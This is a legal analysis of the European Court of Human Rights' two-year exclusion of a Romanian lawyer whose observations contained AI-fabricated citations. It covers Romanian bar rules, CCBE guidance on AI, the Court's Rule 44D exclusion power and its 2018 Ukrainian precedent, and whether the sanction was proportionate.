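Models can now tell fairly well whether a judgment supports a claim, if they are given the right judgment. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, wrote 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Some were true, some contradicted the decision, and some had no basis in it. They gave seven models the full decision along with each claim, and the best models classified up to 97% correctly. The models were worse at detecting missing support than contradictions. They did worst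 when a claim said that the decision had discussed a plausible precedent that appears nowhere in it.

That weakness is a problem for lawyers because a tired human reader is also likely to miss a citation that is merely irrelevant. A 3% error rate would mean about one wrong result in a document with 40 citations, and the lawyer would not know which one.

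## A lawyer's duty to check, in Romanian law and bar guidance

The Chamber based the lawyer's duty to check her citations partly on Romanian law and professional rules. Both are more general than the Court's own standard of professional prudence, and none of the provisions described below mentions AI or citations.

### The Romanian rules

Law no. 51/1995, which regulates lawyers in Romania, requires them to study their cases thoroughly and to act with conscientiousness and professional probity. A culpable failure to do so is a disciplinary offence. The duty of thorough study is probably the closest the law comes to requiring lawyers to check citations, since a lawyer who relies on judgments she has never opened has not studied the case thoroughly.

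The profession writes the more detailed rules itself. The main text is the *Statut din 2011 al profesiei de avocat*, which the national association of Romanian bars (UNBR) adopted in December 2011 and has amended since. Parliament did not pass this statute, but it binds every lawyer because Article 3 makes lawyers subject to the law, the statute and the profession's code of ethics.

Article 7 of the statute requires lawyers to perform their duties conscientiously, honourably and with professional probity towards clients and public authorities. Article 11 requires "loyal" conduct towards the courts, and Article 12 makes continuing training a duty as well as a right. Article 7 seems the best fit for unchecked citations because a lawyer can fail to be conscientious without intending harm. Article 11 fits less well because loyalty suggests honesty, and a lawyer who believed her citations were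 genuine could say she had been careless but not disloyal.

Article 7 also contains a possible defence. Lawyers do not face discipline for what they argue before a court, orally or in writing, if they respect the rules of professional ethics. This lets them argue unpopular positions without fear of their own bar, and it would presumably cover a strained reading of a real judgment. It probably would not cover an invented judgment, because the ethics condition depends on whether the lawyer worked conscientiously.

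### European guidance on AI

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) represents the bars of European countries. Its code of conduct dates from 1988 and binds lawyers in all the member countries, according to its Romanian translation, *Codul Deontologic*. The CCBE's guides on AI are not binding. Lupu (2022), in *Considerații relative la recentul Ghid privind utilizarea inteligenței artificiale (IA)*, describes the launch of an early guide on 31 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

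CCBE (2025) published the most relevant guide, on generative AI, on 2 October 2025 to raise awareness among lawyers. It warns of fictional case-law and of quotations falsely attributed to judges, two of the faults the Chamber found. A disciplinary body could use the guide as evidence of what a competent lawyer should have known by that date. But the Romanian lawyer may have filed her observations earlier, as their date is not public.

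The CCBE advises lawyers to verify AI output before using it "where the use case requires". It accepts unverified output only for certain tasks, for example where there is no risk or where the recipient knows the text is unchecked and understands the risks. A court filing is not free of risk, but the exception for informed recipients, read literally, would let a lawyer file unchecked observations with a warning on the cover. The Chamber's version of the duty rules this out, since the lawyer had to check every reference and argument before submitting them. A warning would also leave the checking to the Court, and the time the Court spent on checking was part of the harm the Chamber complained of.

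The CCBE's principle of competence fits the Romanian lawyer's case better than its principles on honesty. The CCBE interprets competence as including a duty to learn about the technical products a lawyer uses, including their limitations, so ignorance of hallucinations would be part of the fault rather than an excuse. The honesty principles would not clearly apply, because they forbid a lawyer to "knowingly" give a court false or misleading information, and someone who has not checked a citation may not know that it is false.

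**Confidentiality.** The CCBE is stricter about client data, which it says lawyers should not enter into a generative AI tool without safeguards, such as a contract that requires the provider to keep it confidential or a system that runs on the firm's own machines. A lawyer can breach confidentiality just by typing a prompt. The CCBE also points out that translation tools, PDF readers and text editors now often contain AI without users realising. This matters in Strasbourg cases because a Romanian lawyer will usually have a file in Romanian and must normally write the observations in English or French.

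Romanian rules are even stricter. Under Articles 8 and 9 of the statute, professional secrecy has no time limit, breaching it is a "grave" disciplinary offence, and not even the client can release the lawyer from it. So a client's consent probably would not allow the lawyer to upload the case file to a chatbot. Pasting draft observations into an AI citation checker might also reveal information about the client, whereas looking up a judgment on HUDOC does not.

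**Telling the client.** The CCBE says lawyers should tell a client that they use AI only if they can reasonably assume that the client, once informed, would object, set conditions or have reservations. Some clients demand AI and others forbid it, so the CCBE leaves a good deal to the lawyer's judgment. An applicant in Strasbourg would almost certainly have reservations about AI research that nobody was going to check. The advice does not cover telling the court.

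The CCBE's *Technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (March 2026) adds more practical advice. It says lawyers should know enough about the technology to recognise tools they should not use and to realise when they need help from an IT specialist. This guide does not bind them either.

### What Romanian lawyers have heard from their own profession

The CCBE's 2025 guide lists guidance on AI from the Czech Republic, Estonia, Poland and many other countries, but none from Romania. The Bucharest Bar has posted the guide in French on its website. UNBR seems to have dealt with AI mainly through training and proposals for new legislation, neither of which creates a binding rule on checking AI output.

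A Romanian lawyer can still learn about the risk through training. The profession's training institute, INPPA, has a syllabus on the ethics of AI, *Etica utilizării inteligenței artificiale în activitatea avocațială* (2026). It covers hallucinations as a limit of the technology, and competence, confidentiality and loyalty to the client as the principles at stake.

Legislation has been slower. UNBR's *Raport GL1 Teze prealabile lege avocatura* (2025), an outline for a new law on the profession, has a heading on AI in lawyers' work. On 14 October 2026, members of parliament from several parties introduced a bill to amend Law no. 51/1995. UNBR supported it four days later in a statement reported in AGERPRES's *Uniunea Barourilor* (2026). UNBR argued that an AI answer does not in itself come with a lawyer's professional secrecy, independence, ethical duties and liability, and that people who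 use an online legal service should know whether the answer is automatic and whether a professional is responsible for it.

At a Senate committee debate on 29 October, UNBR's president, Traian Briciu, rejected some people's interpretation of the bill as an attempt to ban AI, according to UNBR's *Comunicat de presă* (2026). UNBR objected to unauthorised legal services and to platforms that misleadingly present automated answers as checked by specialists. The participants planned to resume the following week and go through a revised text article by article.

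Two weeks after that debate, the President of the Court excluded a Romanian lawyer for a rather similar fault. By submitting the observations as a lawyer, the lawyer implied that a professional had checked them. The bill's supporters were thinking of unlicensed services, and wanted to ensure that a qualified person takes responsibility. But the observations in Strasbourg contained false citations even though a qualified person had taken responsibility for them.

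### Who answers for a filing

According to the European Court of Human Rights, the lawyer who lost her right to appear had submitted the observations. It is not public whether the other representative signed them, read them or had any part in them. The outcome suggests that the Court considers who was responsible for a document rather than automatically punishing everyone who acts for the applicant.

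It is less clear what would happen if two representatives signed a document that only one of them had drafted. The Chamber described a duty to check AI-generated text "before submitting" it, and a co-signatory who had not read the text would struggle to explain why that duty applied only to the drafter. A co-signatory who did not know that AI was involved would have a better excuse, but still a weak one, because opening a few of the cited judgments would have shown that something was wrong.

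Delegating the draft to a junior does not protect a lawyer much either. The CCBE holds lawyers responsible for their own work and for what they tell courts, and a junior's draft becomes the lawyer's own statement when she files it. The Canadian lawyer who blamed her staff and then a law student was trying to avoid this responsibility. A junior who is also a member of the bar might face discipline too, but that would not excuse the person who filed the document.

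*Rezumatul tezei* (2023), the summary of a thesis on Romanian lawyers' professional liability, treats the firm's liability and a possible collective liability as separate questions. A client who lost money because of false citations might therefore have a compensation claim against more people than the bar could discipline.

Software has no independent legal responsibility, and INPPA's syllabus lists this among AI's limits and distinguishes a tool from a decision-maker. The rules on secrecy show most clearly how a chatbot differs from a trainee. Article 9 of the statute extends the duty of secrecy to the people who work with a lawyer and requires the lawyer to tell them about it. A lawyer can tell a trainee, but with a chatbot she has to rely on a contract with the company that runs it or on technical safeguards, as the CCBE recommends.

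### Discipline in Romania

Romania has one bar for each county and one for Bucharest, and a lawyer can belong to only one of them. The lawyer is presumably a member of the Iași Bar, since the Court consulted it. The bar did not reply.

A complaint against a lawyer goes to the council of her bar, which can also start a case on its own initiative. Romanian courts and prosecutors must forward any complaint they receive about a lawyer. The bar's disciplinary commission decides the case. The lawyer, the head of the bar or the president of the national bar association (UNBR) can challenge the decision before UNBR's central disciplinary commission. After that, the dispute can usually go to the administrative courts.

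The penalties are a reprimand, a warning, a fine, a temporary ban on practising and exclusion from the profession. An early version of the law, quoted in CRJM's *Culegere Decizii C Const profesia avocat* (2015), set the fine at 10,000 to 100,000 lei, which is 1 to 10 lei today because Romania removed four zeros from its currency in 2005. It set the ban at one month to one year. A lawyer who did not pay the fine within 30 days could not practise until she did.

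A one-year ban would be half as long as the Strasbourg exclusion but much harsher for most lawyers, since it would stop all their legal work. Few lawyers in Iași can earn their living mainly from cases before the Court.

### What the exclusion changes at home

The exclusion does not automatically take away the lawyer's right to practise in Romania, as Hodea (2026) reports in *O avocată din România, interzisă doi ani la CEDO din cauza AI-ului*. Article 14 of Law no. 51/1995, reprinted in Hamangiu's *Legislatia profesiei de avocat* (2024), lists what makes a person unworthy to be a lawyer, including exclusion from the profession for serious disciplinary offences and a ban on practising for the period set by a court judgment or disciplinary decision.

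The Strasbourg order fits neither description, because it covers only one international court and the President of the Court is not a disciplinary body of the Romanian legal profession. So unless her bar decides otherwise, she can still advise clients and appear in Romanian courts, and even argue there that the State has broken the Convention.

If the Iași Bar opened a case, it would have to decide for itself whether she had broken Romanian rules. It could start from her admissions to the Chamber, and anyone with the document can check it against HUDOC. She could explain how she produced the draft, because Article 8 of the statute lets a lawyer facing discipline reveal confidential information strictly necessary for her defence.

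As of early December 2026, neither the Iași Bar nor UNBR was known to have made a public statement or taken any disciplinary step since 18 November. No Romanian court decision on fabricated citations was known either.

Rule 36 requires advocates to hold a licence in a Convention State, so a lawyer banned by the Iași Bar could not normally represent applicants before the Court, even after the two-year exclusion had ended.

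## The Court's power to exclude a lawyer

The Court had excluded at least one lawyer before the Romanian case, under a different rule and with fewer safeguards.

### The permanent ban of 2018

On 12 December 2018 the Court announced that it had permanently banned a Ukrainian lawyer from representing or otherwise assisting applicants in pending and future cases. The web page *Unprecedented lifelong exclusion of a Ukrainian lawyer* reproduces the announcement. The Court accused the lawyer of "fraudulent and abusive behaviour". It said she had submitted documents with obvious signs of forgery in a number of applications, and in several others had applied on behalf of people who had died, without telling the Court that they were dead.

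The lawyer seems to have had many clients. According to press reports, she chaired a human rights organisation in Luhansk and had tried to "flood" the Court with applications about the fighting in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. The human rights scholar Leyla-Denisa Obreja cites these reports in *ECtHR Orders Permanent Ban*, a February 2019 commentary in the Harvard International Law Journal.

The Court therefore had to reach many applicants who might not know that they had lost their lawyer. It normally writes to the lawyer, and under Rule 37 a letter to the lawyer counts as a letter to the client. It could not do that here, so it decided to write to the applicants themselves at their last known home addresses. Because the post could not reach some areas, the Court also asked the media to publicise the ban. This would explain why the Court published her name in 2018, though it did not name the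 Romanian lawyer in 2026.

Clients needed a representative once the Court had notified the Government of their application, and the Court asked those already at that stage to appoint a new one. The others could appoint a new representative at any time, or wait until they needed one.

The Court asked the Ukrainian Government to inform the national bar association of the decision and the reasons for it. The bar objected within two days. The Ukrainian National Bar Association's *BCU will appeal to the CCBE* (2018) argued that, if the press release reflected the decision accurately, the Court had presumed a lawyer guilty despite having earlier recognised a presumption of innocence for lawyers. The bar planned to take the matter to the CCBE and feared that Ukrainian courts, for which Strasbourg decisions are a source of law, would use the ban to remove any Ukrainian lawyer from a case.

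That fear seems exaggerated, because the Court banned one person for her own conduct, under a rule about its own proceedings. The complaint about a presumption of guilt is harder to assess because the Court published its conclusions about the lawyer but none of the evidence for them.

### Obreja's criticism

The 2018 ban rested on Rule 36 § 4 (b) as it then stood. It allowed the president of a Chamber, in exceptional circumstances and at any stage of the procedure, to direct that a representative "may no longer represent or assist the applicant" and that the applicant should find another representative. The rules the Court issued in August 2021 contain the same wording.

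Obreja's main objection is that this wording covers only a single case. The power belonged to the president of one Chamber and concerned "the applicant", in the singular. No rule mentioned a permanent ban. Obreja concludes that the decision was probably *ultra vires*, meaning the Court had no power to make it.

This argument is strong for future cases and weaker for pending ones. The presidents of the Chambers could presumably have removed the lawyer from each pending case, and a single order would have had the same result with less paperwork. But the old rule can hardly apply to an application that nobody has lodged yet, since there is no applicant to look for another lawyer. The judges seem to have taken a broader view of their powers even before the ban, judging by their warning in *Stevančević* about bans on individual lawyers.

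Obreja considered whether other rules might support the ban. Rule 44B lets the president of a Chamber take any appropriate steps when a party disobeys an order of the Court on the conduct of the proceedings. When a representative made "abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or prolix submissions", the old Rule 44D let the president exclude the representative from the proceedings, refuse the submissions or make any other order he or she considered appropriate. Obreja accepted that "any other order" could be read broadly enough to include a general ban, but thought that the rule still applied only within one set of proceedings.

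Obreja also criticised how the Court had reached its decision. The Court published no reasons beyond the short announcement and did not identify the judge or Chamber responsible. Nobody outside the Court knew how it had established the forgery, or whether it had worked with the Ukrainian authorities. The rules provided no appeal, although under a Council of Europe recommendation of 2000, lawyers facing discipline should be able to take part in the proceedings and apply for judicial review. Obreja added that publicly calling a lawyer fraudulent without any criminal proceedings might have infringed the right to reputation under Article 8 of the Convention, but conceded that it was too early to tell.

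Parts of Obreja's criticism go further than the evidence. Obreja writes that it is unclear whether the lawyer had a chance to defend herself, but then says the press release makes it apparent that the Court did not respect these safeguards. A short press release that does not mention a hearing is weak evidence that the Court did not hear her. The complaint about missing reasons is much better founded, since published reasons would have shown whether the Court heard her.

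Obreja also asked why the Court had not simply excluded the forged documents and let the lawyer continue. Excluding the documents might have been enough for one forgery in one case. But it would not have dealt with the applications on behalf of dead people, and the judges would have had to check every later document from the lawyer for forgery.

Obreja wanted the Court to write down rules and safeguards for temporary and permanent bans. Those rules would leave open the harder question of how an international court can discipline lawyers at all when their right to practise comes from national bars.

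### The amendment of February 2022

On 7 February 2022, three years after Obreja's article, the Court amended Rules 36 and 44D. It is unknown whether the article influenced the change. The amendment moved some of the old provisions and entirely replaced the content of Rule 44D, so texts from before 2022 that mention Rule 44D refer to its old content.

| Power | Until February 2022 | Since February 2022 |
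|---|---|---|
| Refuse inappropriate submissions | Rule 44D: president of the Chamber | Rule 36 § 4 (b): president of the Chamber |
| Remove a representative from one case | Rule 36 § 4 (b), in exceptional circumstances; or Rule 44D, for inappropriate submissions | Rule 36 § 4 (c): only in exceptional circumstances, and after the representative has had a chance to comment |
| Exclude a representative from all cases | No express rule; the Court relied on Rule 36 § 4 (b) in 2018 | Rule 44D: President of the Court, on a proposal by a Chamber |

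The new Rule 44D removes Obreja's main objection. It allows the President of the Court to bar a lawyer, for a definite or indefinite period, from representing or assisting "a party before the Court". By contrast, Rule 36 § 4 (c) now includes the words "in those proceedings", which limit it to one case. Someone who agreed with Obreja could see these words as a sign that the old rule never reached further, but they may only be there to separate two powers that the old rules did not.

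The amendment also addresses several of the procedural complaints. A Chamber must now give reasons for proposing an exclusion, and the President of the Court must give reasons for ordering one. The lawyer, the Government and the bar must have a chance to comment before the decision. In 2018 the Ukrainian bar heard about the ban only afterwards, through its Government.

The Court has only partly addressed the complaint about secrecy. The lawyer now has a right to be told of a reasoned decision, but Rule 44D does not require the Court to publish it. In practice, the Registry explained the Romanian exclusion in much more detail than the Ukrainian one.

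Other criticisms still apply. The rules do not define "exceptional circumstances", and there is no appeal. Rule 44D also has no procedure for settling disputed facts, such as whether a document is forged. This gap matters less for fabricated citations than it did in 2018. The judges may need help from Ukraine to find out whether a Ukrainian certificate is genuine, but they can look up their own judgments. The Romanian lawyer also admitted that there were mistakes, so the dispute was mostly about how serious they were.

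The amendment also gave lawyers more protection against removal from a single case. Under the old Rule 44D, a president could remove a lawyer for misleading or merely long-winded submissions. Rule 36 § 4 (c) now requires the president to find exceptional circumstances and ask for the lawyer's comments first, which Rule 44D did not. Rule 36 § 4 (b) still contains the phrase "any other order", which a president might in theory use to remove a lawyer without meeting these conditions. That would make the conditions pointless, so the judges probably did not intend it.

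The new rule may not help the Ukrainian lawyer. Only a person excluded "under paragraph 1" of Rule 44D can ask the President to restore their rights, and the Court banned this lawyer under Rule 36. The President might well accept a request from her anyway, but no provision clearly entitles her to make one.

### The rules in force in November 2026

The latest known English edition of the European Court of Human Rights' rules took effect on 15 September 2025. A French copy from August 2026 still has the exclusion power at Rule 44D, and the November 2026 press release cites the same paragraphs for the same purposes.

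During 2026 the Court considered changing Rule 36 so that independent representatives could be appointed for children, people with restricted legal capacity and others in a comparable situation. It consulted the CCBE, and CCBE (2026) sets out the draft alongside the CCBE's own suggestions. The draft would add a paragraph to Rule 36 and another to Rule 44, which deals with third parties, and would adjust the description of who may act as a representative. It would not change Rule 44D or the powers in Rule 36 § 4 (b) and (c), so the rules on exclusion would have been the same even if the Court had adopted the draft by November.

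The CCBE also observes that the Court sets its own rules, subject to some consultation. The judges who may have to propose or order an exclusion therefore also write the rule that allows it, and could change it again.

### How an exclusion comes about

Rule 44D applies to representatives, not to applicants who argue their own case. It covers the representation of any party, so the President could also exclude a private advocate who assists a Government. Whether the rule applies to a Government's Agent is less clear, because Agents act under Rule 35 and need not be advocates.

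Under Rule 44D, the President can exclude a representative only if the circumstances are exceptional and he considers that the representative's conduct warrants it. The conduct does not have to be dishonest or occur in written submissions. The President did not have to accept the Chamber's view that the Romanian case was exceptional. The rule provides that he "may" exclude a lawyer, so he can refuse even if a Chamber has made a good case.

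The proposal to exclude a lawyer must come from a Chamber, so a single judge or a Committee of three who found fabricated citations would apparently have to persuade a Chamber to take the matter up. This could matter because many weak applications never reach a Chamber. The rule refers to "a" Chamber rather than the one dealing with the application, so it could allow such a transfer.

Rule 44D does not specify whether the President can change the Chamber's proposal, for example by ordering one year instead of two. The question did not arise in 2026, because the President accepted the proposed period. It would also be awkward if the President were the judge elected for the State concerned, because he would sit in the Chamber that makes the proposal and then decide whether to accept it. The rule makes no special provision for this, though the general rules on when a judge must step aside might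 help.

Under Rule 44D, the lawyer, any Government concerned and any bar association concerned must have "the possibility of submitting comments" before the President decides. In the Romanian case, the Court also let them reply to each other's comments, which the rule does not require.

The Iași Bar's failure to comment did not affect the validity of the exclusion. The rule requires an invitation to comment but not a reply; otherwise, a bar could protect its members by ignoring the Court's letters. Why the bar did not reply is unknown. It may have wanted to avoid taking a position before a possible disciplinary case of its own, or it may have missed the deadline. The Chamber lost a useful source of information, because the local bar is the body most likely to know whether a lawyer has been in trouble before. The national association did comment and may have provided that information.

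Applicants are not on the list of those who must have a chance to comment, even though they lose their lawyer. According to the press release, the comments were "exchanged between the parties". In the rules, the parties are the applicant and the State, so the applicants in the Romanian case may have seen the comments and answered them. But the Registry may have used "parties" loosely to mean everyone the Chamber had consulted.

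Rule 44D sets no deadline for the Chamber's proposal or the President's decision. It also gives neither of them an express power to suspend the lawyer in the meantime. If the Chamber feared that she would keep filing unreliable documents in the same case, the Chamber's own president could remove her from that case under Rule 36 § 4 (c) while the exclusion procedure continued.

The President can exclude a lawyer for a definite or an indefinite period. The rule sets no minimum or maximum and gives no guidance on the choice. A lawyer excluded indefinitely can apply to have the exclusion lifted, which makes it a little less final than the 2018 ban, which the Court called permanent.

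The Court must then inform the lawyer, the Government and the bar associations. In 2026 it also informed the applicants, which was sensible although Rule 44D does not require it. The lawyer received the reasons for the decision, but it is unclear whether the two bars did. The reasons would interest the Iași Bar if it were considering disciplinary action, since they should identify the errors and explain why the Chamber found that the lawyer had not checked some references at all.

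No exclusion from all cases is publicly known between the Ukrainian ban of 2018 and the Romanian one, so the Romanian lawyer may be the first person the President has excluded under the new Rule 44D. This is uncertain because the rule lets the Court exclude someone without announcing it. Obreja noted in 2019 that the Court might also have removed lawyers from single cases, and few such decisions were public.

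### Pending and future cases

Rule 44D applies to an individual, not to colleagues or a law firm, so the applicants in the Romanian case could keep their other representative. They therefore still meet the representation requirement in Rule 36 § 2.

According to the Court's French press release, the exclusion also covers the lawyer's other pending cases. Rule 44D supports this, since it has no exception for work already under way. The Registry has not disclosed whether she had any other cases.

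If she did, her clients are probably in much the same position as the Ukrainian lawyer's clients in 2018. Clients whose applications have reached the Government will normally need a new representative, unless the president of the Chamber lets them represent themselves. The new lawyer must send the Court a written authority to act. Her other clients can continue without a lawyer for now.

However, the applicants first have to find out about the ban. The Ukrainian lawyer's clients could learn of hers from the newspapers because the Court had named her. The Court has kept the Romanian lawyer's name private, so her clients depend on a letter from the Court or on the lawyer telling them herself. The Registry mentions informing "the applicants", which in context seems to mean only those in the case with the faulty observations, though the Court may have written to others without saying so.

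People who hire her in the next two years face a similar problem. She can still appear in the Romanian courts, and a client who loses there may expect her to take the case to Strasbourg. The ban on "otherwise assisting" applicants presumably also prevents her from drafting the application for the client to sign or writing observations for another lawyer to submit.

Such a ban on assistance is hard to enforce because the Court knows who signed a document but usually cannot tell who wrote it. It might become suspicious if the same invented judgments reappeared in someone else's observations. Otherwise it has to rely on the excluded lawyer to obey the order and on other lawyers not to help her evade it. The rules set no specific penalty for a lawyer who ignores an exclusion.

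### Restoring the right to appear

Under Rule 44D § 3, an excluded lawyer can send the President a reasoned request to restore her rights. Before deciding, the President may consult the Chamber that proposed the exclusion and any Government or bar association concerned. The Court must inform the lawyer, the Government and the bar association of a decision to restore her rights.

A request for restoration goes to the President of the Court, who made the original decision, unless a new President happens to have taken office since. If the request succeeds, the lawyer regains her rights, but the exclusion is not necessarily found to have been wrong. An appeal would go to someone else, who could find that the exclusion had been wrong from the start.

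The rule does not specify what the request has to show. A lawyer excluded for unchecked citations could reasonably describe what she has done since, such as taking a course on AI or having a colleague look up every reference. She could perhaps also argue that the Chamber got the facts wrong. The wording does not prevent the President from considering such an argument, but it does not require him to.

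There is no waiting period for requesting restoration, so the Romanian lawyer could have applied as soon as she received the decision. The Registry pointed out that the decision leaves this possibility open. But restoration matters most to someone excluded indefinitely, who has no other way back. A two-year exclusion presumably ends by itself, and a request could take up much of the remaining time if the President consults everyone again.

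### Milder measures

The Court has several ways to deal with bad submissions in a single case. Most are quicker than excluding a lawyer under Rule 44D, but they often hurt the applicant more than the lawyer.

Under Rule 36 § 4 (b), the president of the Chamber can refuse all or part of the submissions if they are abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or too long. Observations full of invented case-law are misleading whatever the lawyer intended, and the rule does not mention intention. The president does not need to find exceptional circumstances or ask anyone for comments.

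When the president refuses a document, the applicant loses an argument because of the lawyer's mistake. In a case without a hearing, refusing the whole document could leave the Government's observations unanswered. The president could instead refuse only the passages that rely on false citations, or use the power to make "any other order" to demand a corrected version with a copy of each cited judgment. Demanding a corrected version seems best for the applicant. It would also return the work of checking to the lawyer, although the Court would first have to discover the problem and would probably want to check the new version too.

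Rule 36 § 4 (b) covers the representative of "a party", which would include a Government's lawyers. But since 2022 it has been in a rule titled "Representation of applicants", whereas the old Rule 44D was a general rule about submissions by parties. A Government that filed fabricated citations could argue that the provision no longer applies to it, but the argument is weak because the text uses "party" rather than "applicant".

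**Removal from one case** is the closest alternative to exclusion. Under Rule 36 § 4 (c), the president of the Chamber can order this alone, after giving the representative an opportunity to comment. The Government and the bar have no right to be consulted, and the rule does not require written reasons. The applicant then has to find another lawyer, which can be difficult for someone poor or in prison. It would have been easy in the Romanian case, where there was already a second representative. But the removed lawyer could have kept filing observations in other cases.

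Rule 44C allows the Court to draw inferences against a party who withholds evidence or information, or who "otherwise fails to participate effectively". If a Government refuses to hand over a prison's medical records, for example, the judges can infer that the records would have supported the prisoner. The rule does not suit fabricated citations, because an invented judgment gives the judges no basis for inferring whether guards beat the applicant, and they can check their own case-law directly.

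Rule 44B might be useful if the president ordered corrected observations and never received them, because it would allow him or her to take any appropriate steps. This rule also applies to the party, so an applicant could suffer because the lawyer had ignored the order.

**Rejection of the application** is the harshest outcome for the applicant. Under Article 35 § 3 of the Convention, the Court declares an application inadmissible if it considers it an abuse of the right to apply. The applicant in *Stevančević*, whose application was rejected on this ground, knew about the compensation he had not mentioned. But an applicant whose lawyer relied on a chatbot has probably never heard of the cases cited in the observations, and may not be able to read the English or French in which the observations are written. Rejecting a serious complaint for this reason would punish the applicant for the lawyer's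 fault. Rule 36 § 4 (b) still allows it, since the president's powers over submissions are "without prejudice" to Article 35 § 3.

Rule 44D and Rule 36 § 4 (b) and (c) concern representatives, so they do not clearly cover applicants who represent themselves and write their observations with a chatbot. Article 35 § 3 is more relevant to them. The Court could also simply ignore the invented cases and decide the complaint on its merits, which is probably the sensible response to a layperson who did not know better.

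None of these provisions mentions a fine, although the Czech Constitutional Court fined a lawyer for a similar fault. A president might try to impose one as "any other order". That would be open to the objection Obreja made to the Ukrainian ban, because it would base a serious penalty on a general phrase in a rule about something else. Without a fine, the Court has no measure that directly costs a lawyer money without affecting the applicant's case or the lawyer's other clients.

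## Whether the sanction and the procedure were fair

No signed commentary on the exclusion was known by early December 2026. Coverage such as The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) consisted of news reports. The arguments below for and against the decision are therefore this report's analysis, unless attributed to a named judge, government or court. The standards come mostly from the Court's own judgments about States that punish lawyers.

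### A standard written for States

The Convention does not bind the Court. Under Article 46, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Imanov v. Azerbaijan* (2025), the "High Contracting Parties", which are States, undertake to abide by the Court's judgments. An application must also be directed against a State, so the Romanian lawyer cannot bring one against the Court. She could try to complain about Romania, but Romania only commented on the proposal to exclude her. If the Iași Bar suspended her, however, Romania would have to answer for that under the Convention.

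The Court's standards for States are still a fair test of its own conduct, because a court that tells national judges how to treat lawyers needs a good reason to treat them worse itself. Some of its judges have also made this comparison in *Angerjärv and Greinoman v. Estonia* (2022).

That case concerned two Estonian lawyers whom a county court removed from civil cases in 2017 and 2018. One had argued with the judge about evidence and then asked for her removal. The other had repeatedly failed to file a promised withdrawal of a claim, and had accused the judge of pressuring his client. Neither lawyer could appeal. The disciplinary court of the Estonian bar reviewed both cases and did not find that either man had committed an offence.

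The Strasbourg court held that Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair hearing, did not apply. Each lawyer had been removed from one case and could go on practising, so the removal did not decide his right to work as a lawyer. The court also found the effects too slight for Article 8, which protects private life, to apply. Three of the seven judges disagreed about Article 6. One of them, Georgios Serghides, remarked in a footnote that Rules 36 and 44D, as amended, are compatible with Article 6 because lawyers can now comment before they are excluded, but he was discussing only the right to be heard.

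The majority's reasoning supports the Romanian lawyer more than the result suggests. The majority contrasted removal from one case with a general ban on representing clients before "all or certain" courts. It also cited *Helmut Blum v. Austria* (2016), in which Article 6 did apply to a lawyer who could not act before certain courts for nearly four years. So if a national supreme court excluded a lawyer from all its cases for two years, Article 6 would probably apply.

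Article 6 may not technically apply to the lawyer's exclusion, because it protects rights that exist in national law and her right to appear in Strasbourg comes from the Court's own rules. But that is not a reason to give her a less fair procedure.

### Two years for a failure to check

The Chamber found that the lawyer had failed to check her citations, but did not find that she had meant to deceive anyone. Carelessness can still be a disciplinary offence, although two years may seem long for it. Mondaq's *Austrian Supreme Court Gives AI Generated Appeal Short Shrift* reports that the Austrian court responded to an appeal full of hallucinations by referring to disciplinary case-law under which even negligent inaccuracies can lead to sanctions. The Court also punished the Romanian lawyer less severely than the Ukrainian lawyer it accused of fraud, whom it banned permanently.

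The Court's judgments on lawyers' freedom of expression are weak evidence that it would object if a State imposed a similar exclusion. *The rights of lawyers in the Court's case-law*, a survey by the Court's Registry up to February 2024, lists 21 such cases, and the Court found a violation in 14 of them. But the cases that the survey describes are about lawyers who criticised judges, accused prosecutors, spoke to the press or advertised. The Court protects lawyers' criticism because clients need lawyers who are not afraid of the judge, and that reason does not apply to citing invented judgments.

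The European Court of Human Rights' *Kyprianou v. Cyprus* (2005) shows the difference. In February 2001 Michalakis Kyprianou, an advocate with forty years' experience, was defending a man accused of murder. When the judges interrupted his cross-examination of a police officer, he asked to withdraw from the case. They refused, and he complained that they had been passing *ravasakia* among themselves, a word that can mean love letters. The judges convicted him of contempt of court and, by a majority, jailed him for five days, starting immediately. The presiding judge would have fined him about €130 instead.

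The Grand Chamber found the prison sentence disproportionate. It noted that the Cypriot judges had alternatives, and that the sentence could have a "chilling effect" by making other lawyers too timid to defend their clients properly. Kyprianou argued that he had not lied to the judges or misled them. The Romanian lawyer has a weaker case on this point, because she put false statements of law before the Court, even if she believed them. Her penalty was also much milder than prison.

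*Imanov* is more useful to the Romanian lawyer. Yalchin Imanov, an Azerbaijani lawyer, visited a client in Gobustan Prison in August 2017 and saw that he was injured. Imanov told journalists that, according to the client, prison staff had tortured him. The Prison Service complained to the bar association, and in 2019 the courts disbarred Imanov at the bar's request. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of his freedom of expression and his right to respect for private life, partly because the Azerbaijani courts had not explained why they chose disbarment, the harshest penalty available.

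The Registry's press release reports why the Chamber considered the circumstances exceptional, but it too does not explain why the Chamber proposed two years instead of six months, or why removing the lawyer from this one case would not have been enough. The lawyer has received the reasons, and they may well deal with both points. If they do not, the Court has failed to explain its choice of sanction, as it criticised Azerbaijan for doing, though here the penalty was far smaller and the lawyer's fault was real.

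There is a decent argument for removing her from only the one application, since the Registry does not mention faulty citations in any of her other cases. But a lawyer who files a document with many unchecked references probably has a bad working method and uses it in other cases too.

That justifies excluding her from all cases better than it justifies the length of the exclusion. A lawyer can learn to look up citations in much less than two years, so the rest of the period has to be justified by deterrence or the seriousness of what she did. She could ask to return early once she can show that she works differently, which makes the length easier to defend. From what is public, a general exclusion seems defensible, but two years seems rather severe.

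### Fair warning

When a State restricts a Convention right such as freedom of expression, the restriction must be "prescribed by law". People must be able to foresee, at least roughly, what conduct will be penalised. Rule 44D gives them little guidance because it refers only to "exceptional circumstances" and leaves the rest to the President and the Chamber.

The Estonian provision in *Angerjärv and Greinoman* was more specific. It allowed a judge to remove a lawyer who was dishonest, incompetent or irresponsible, who obstructed the case in bad faith, or who repeatedly disobeyed the court. Judge Frédéric Krenc, dissenting together with Judge Andreas Zünd, still thought it was "drafted in very broad terms". He would presumably say the same of a rule that lists no grounds.

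However, the lawyer had clearer warning of her duty than of the penalty. In 2017 the Court demanded a high level of prudence from lawyers and threatened bans for negligent misuse of its resources. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English court held that lawyers who do research with AI must check it against authoritative sources before they use it. The judges compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee. Their ruling does not bind a Romanian lawyer, and she may have filed her observations before it, but she should have known without it to open a judgment before citing it.

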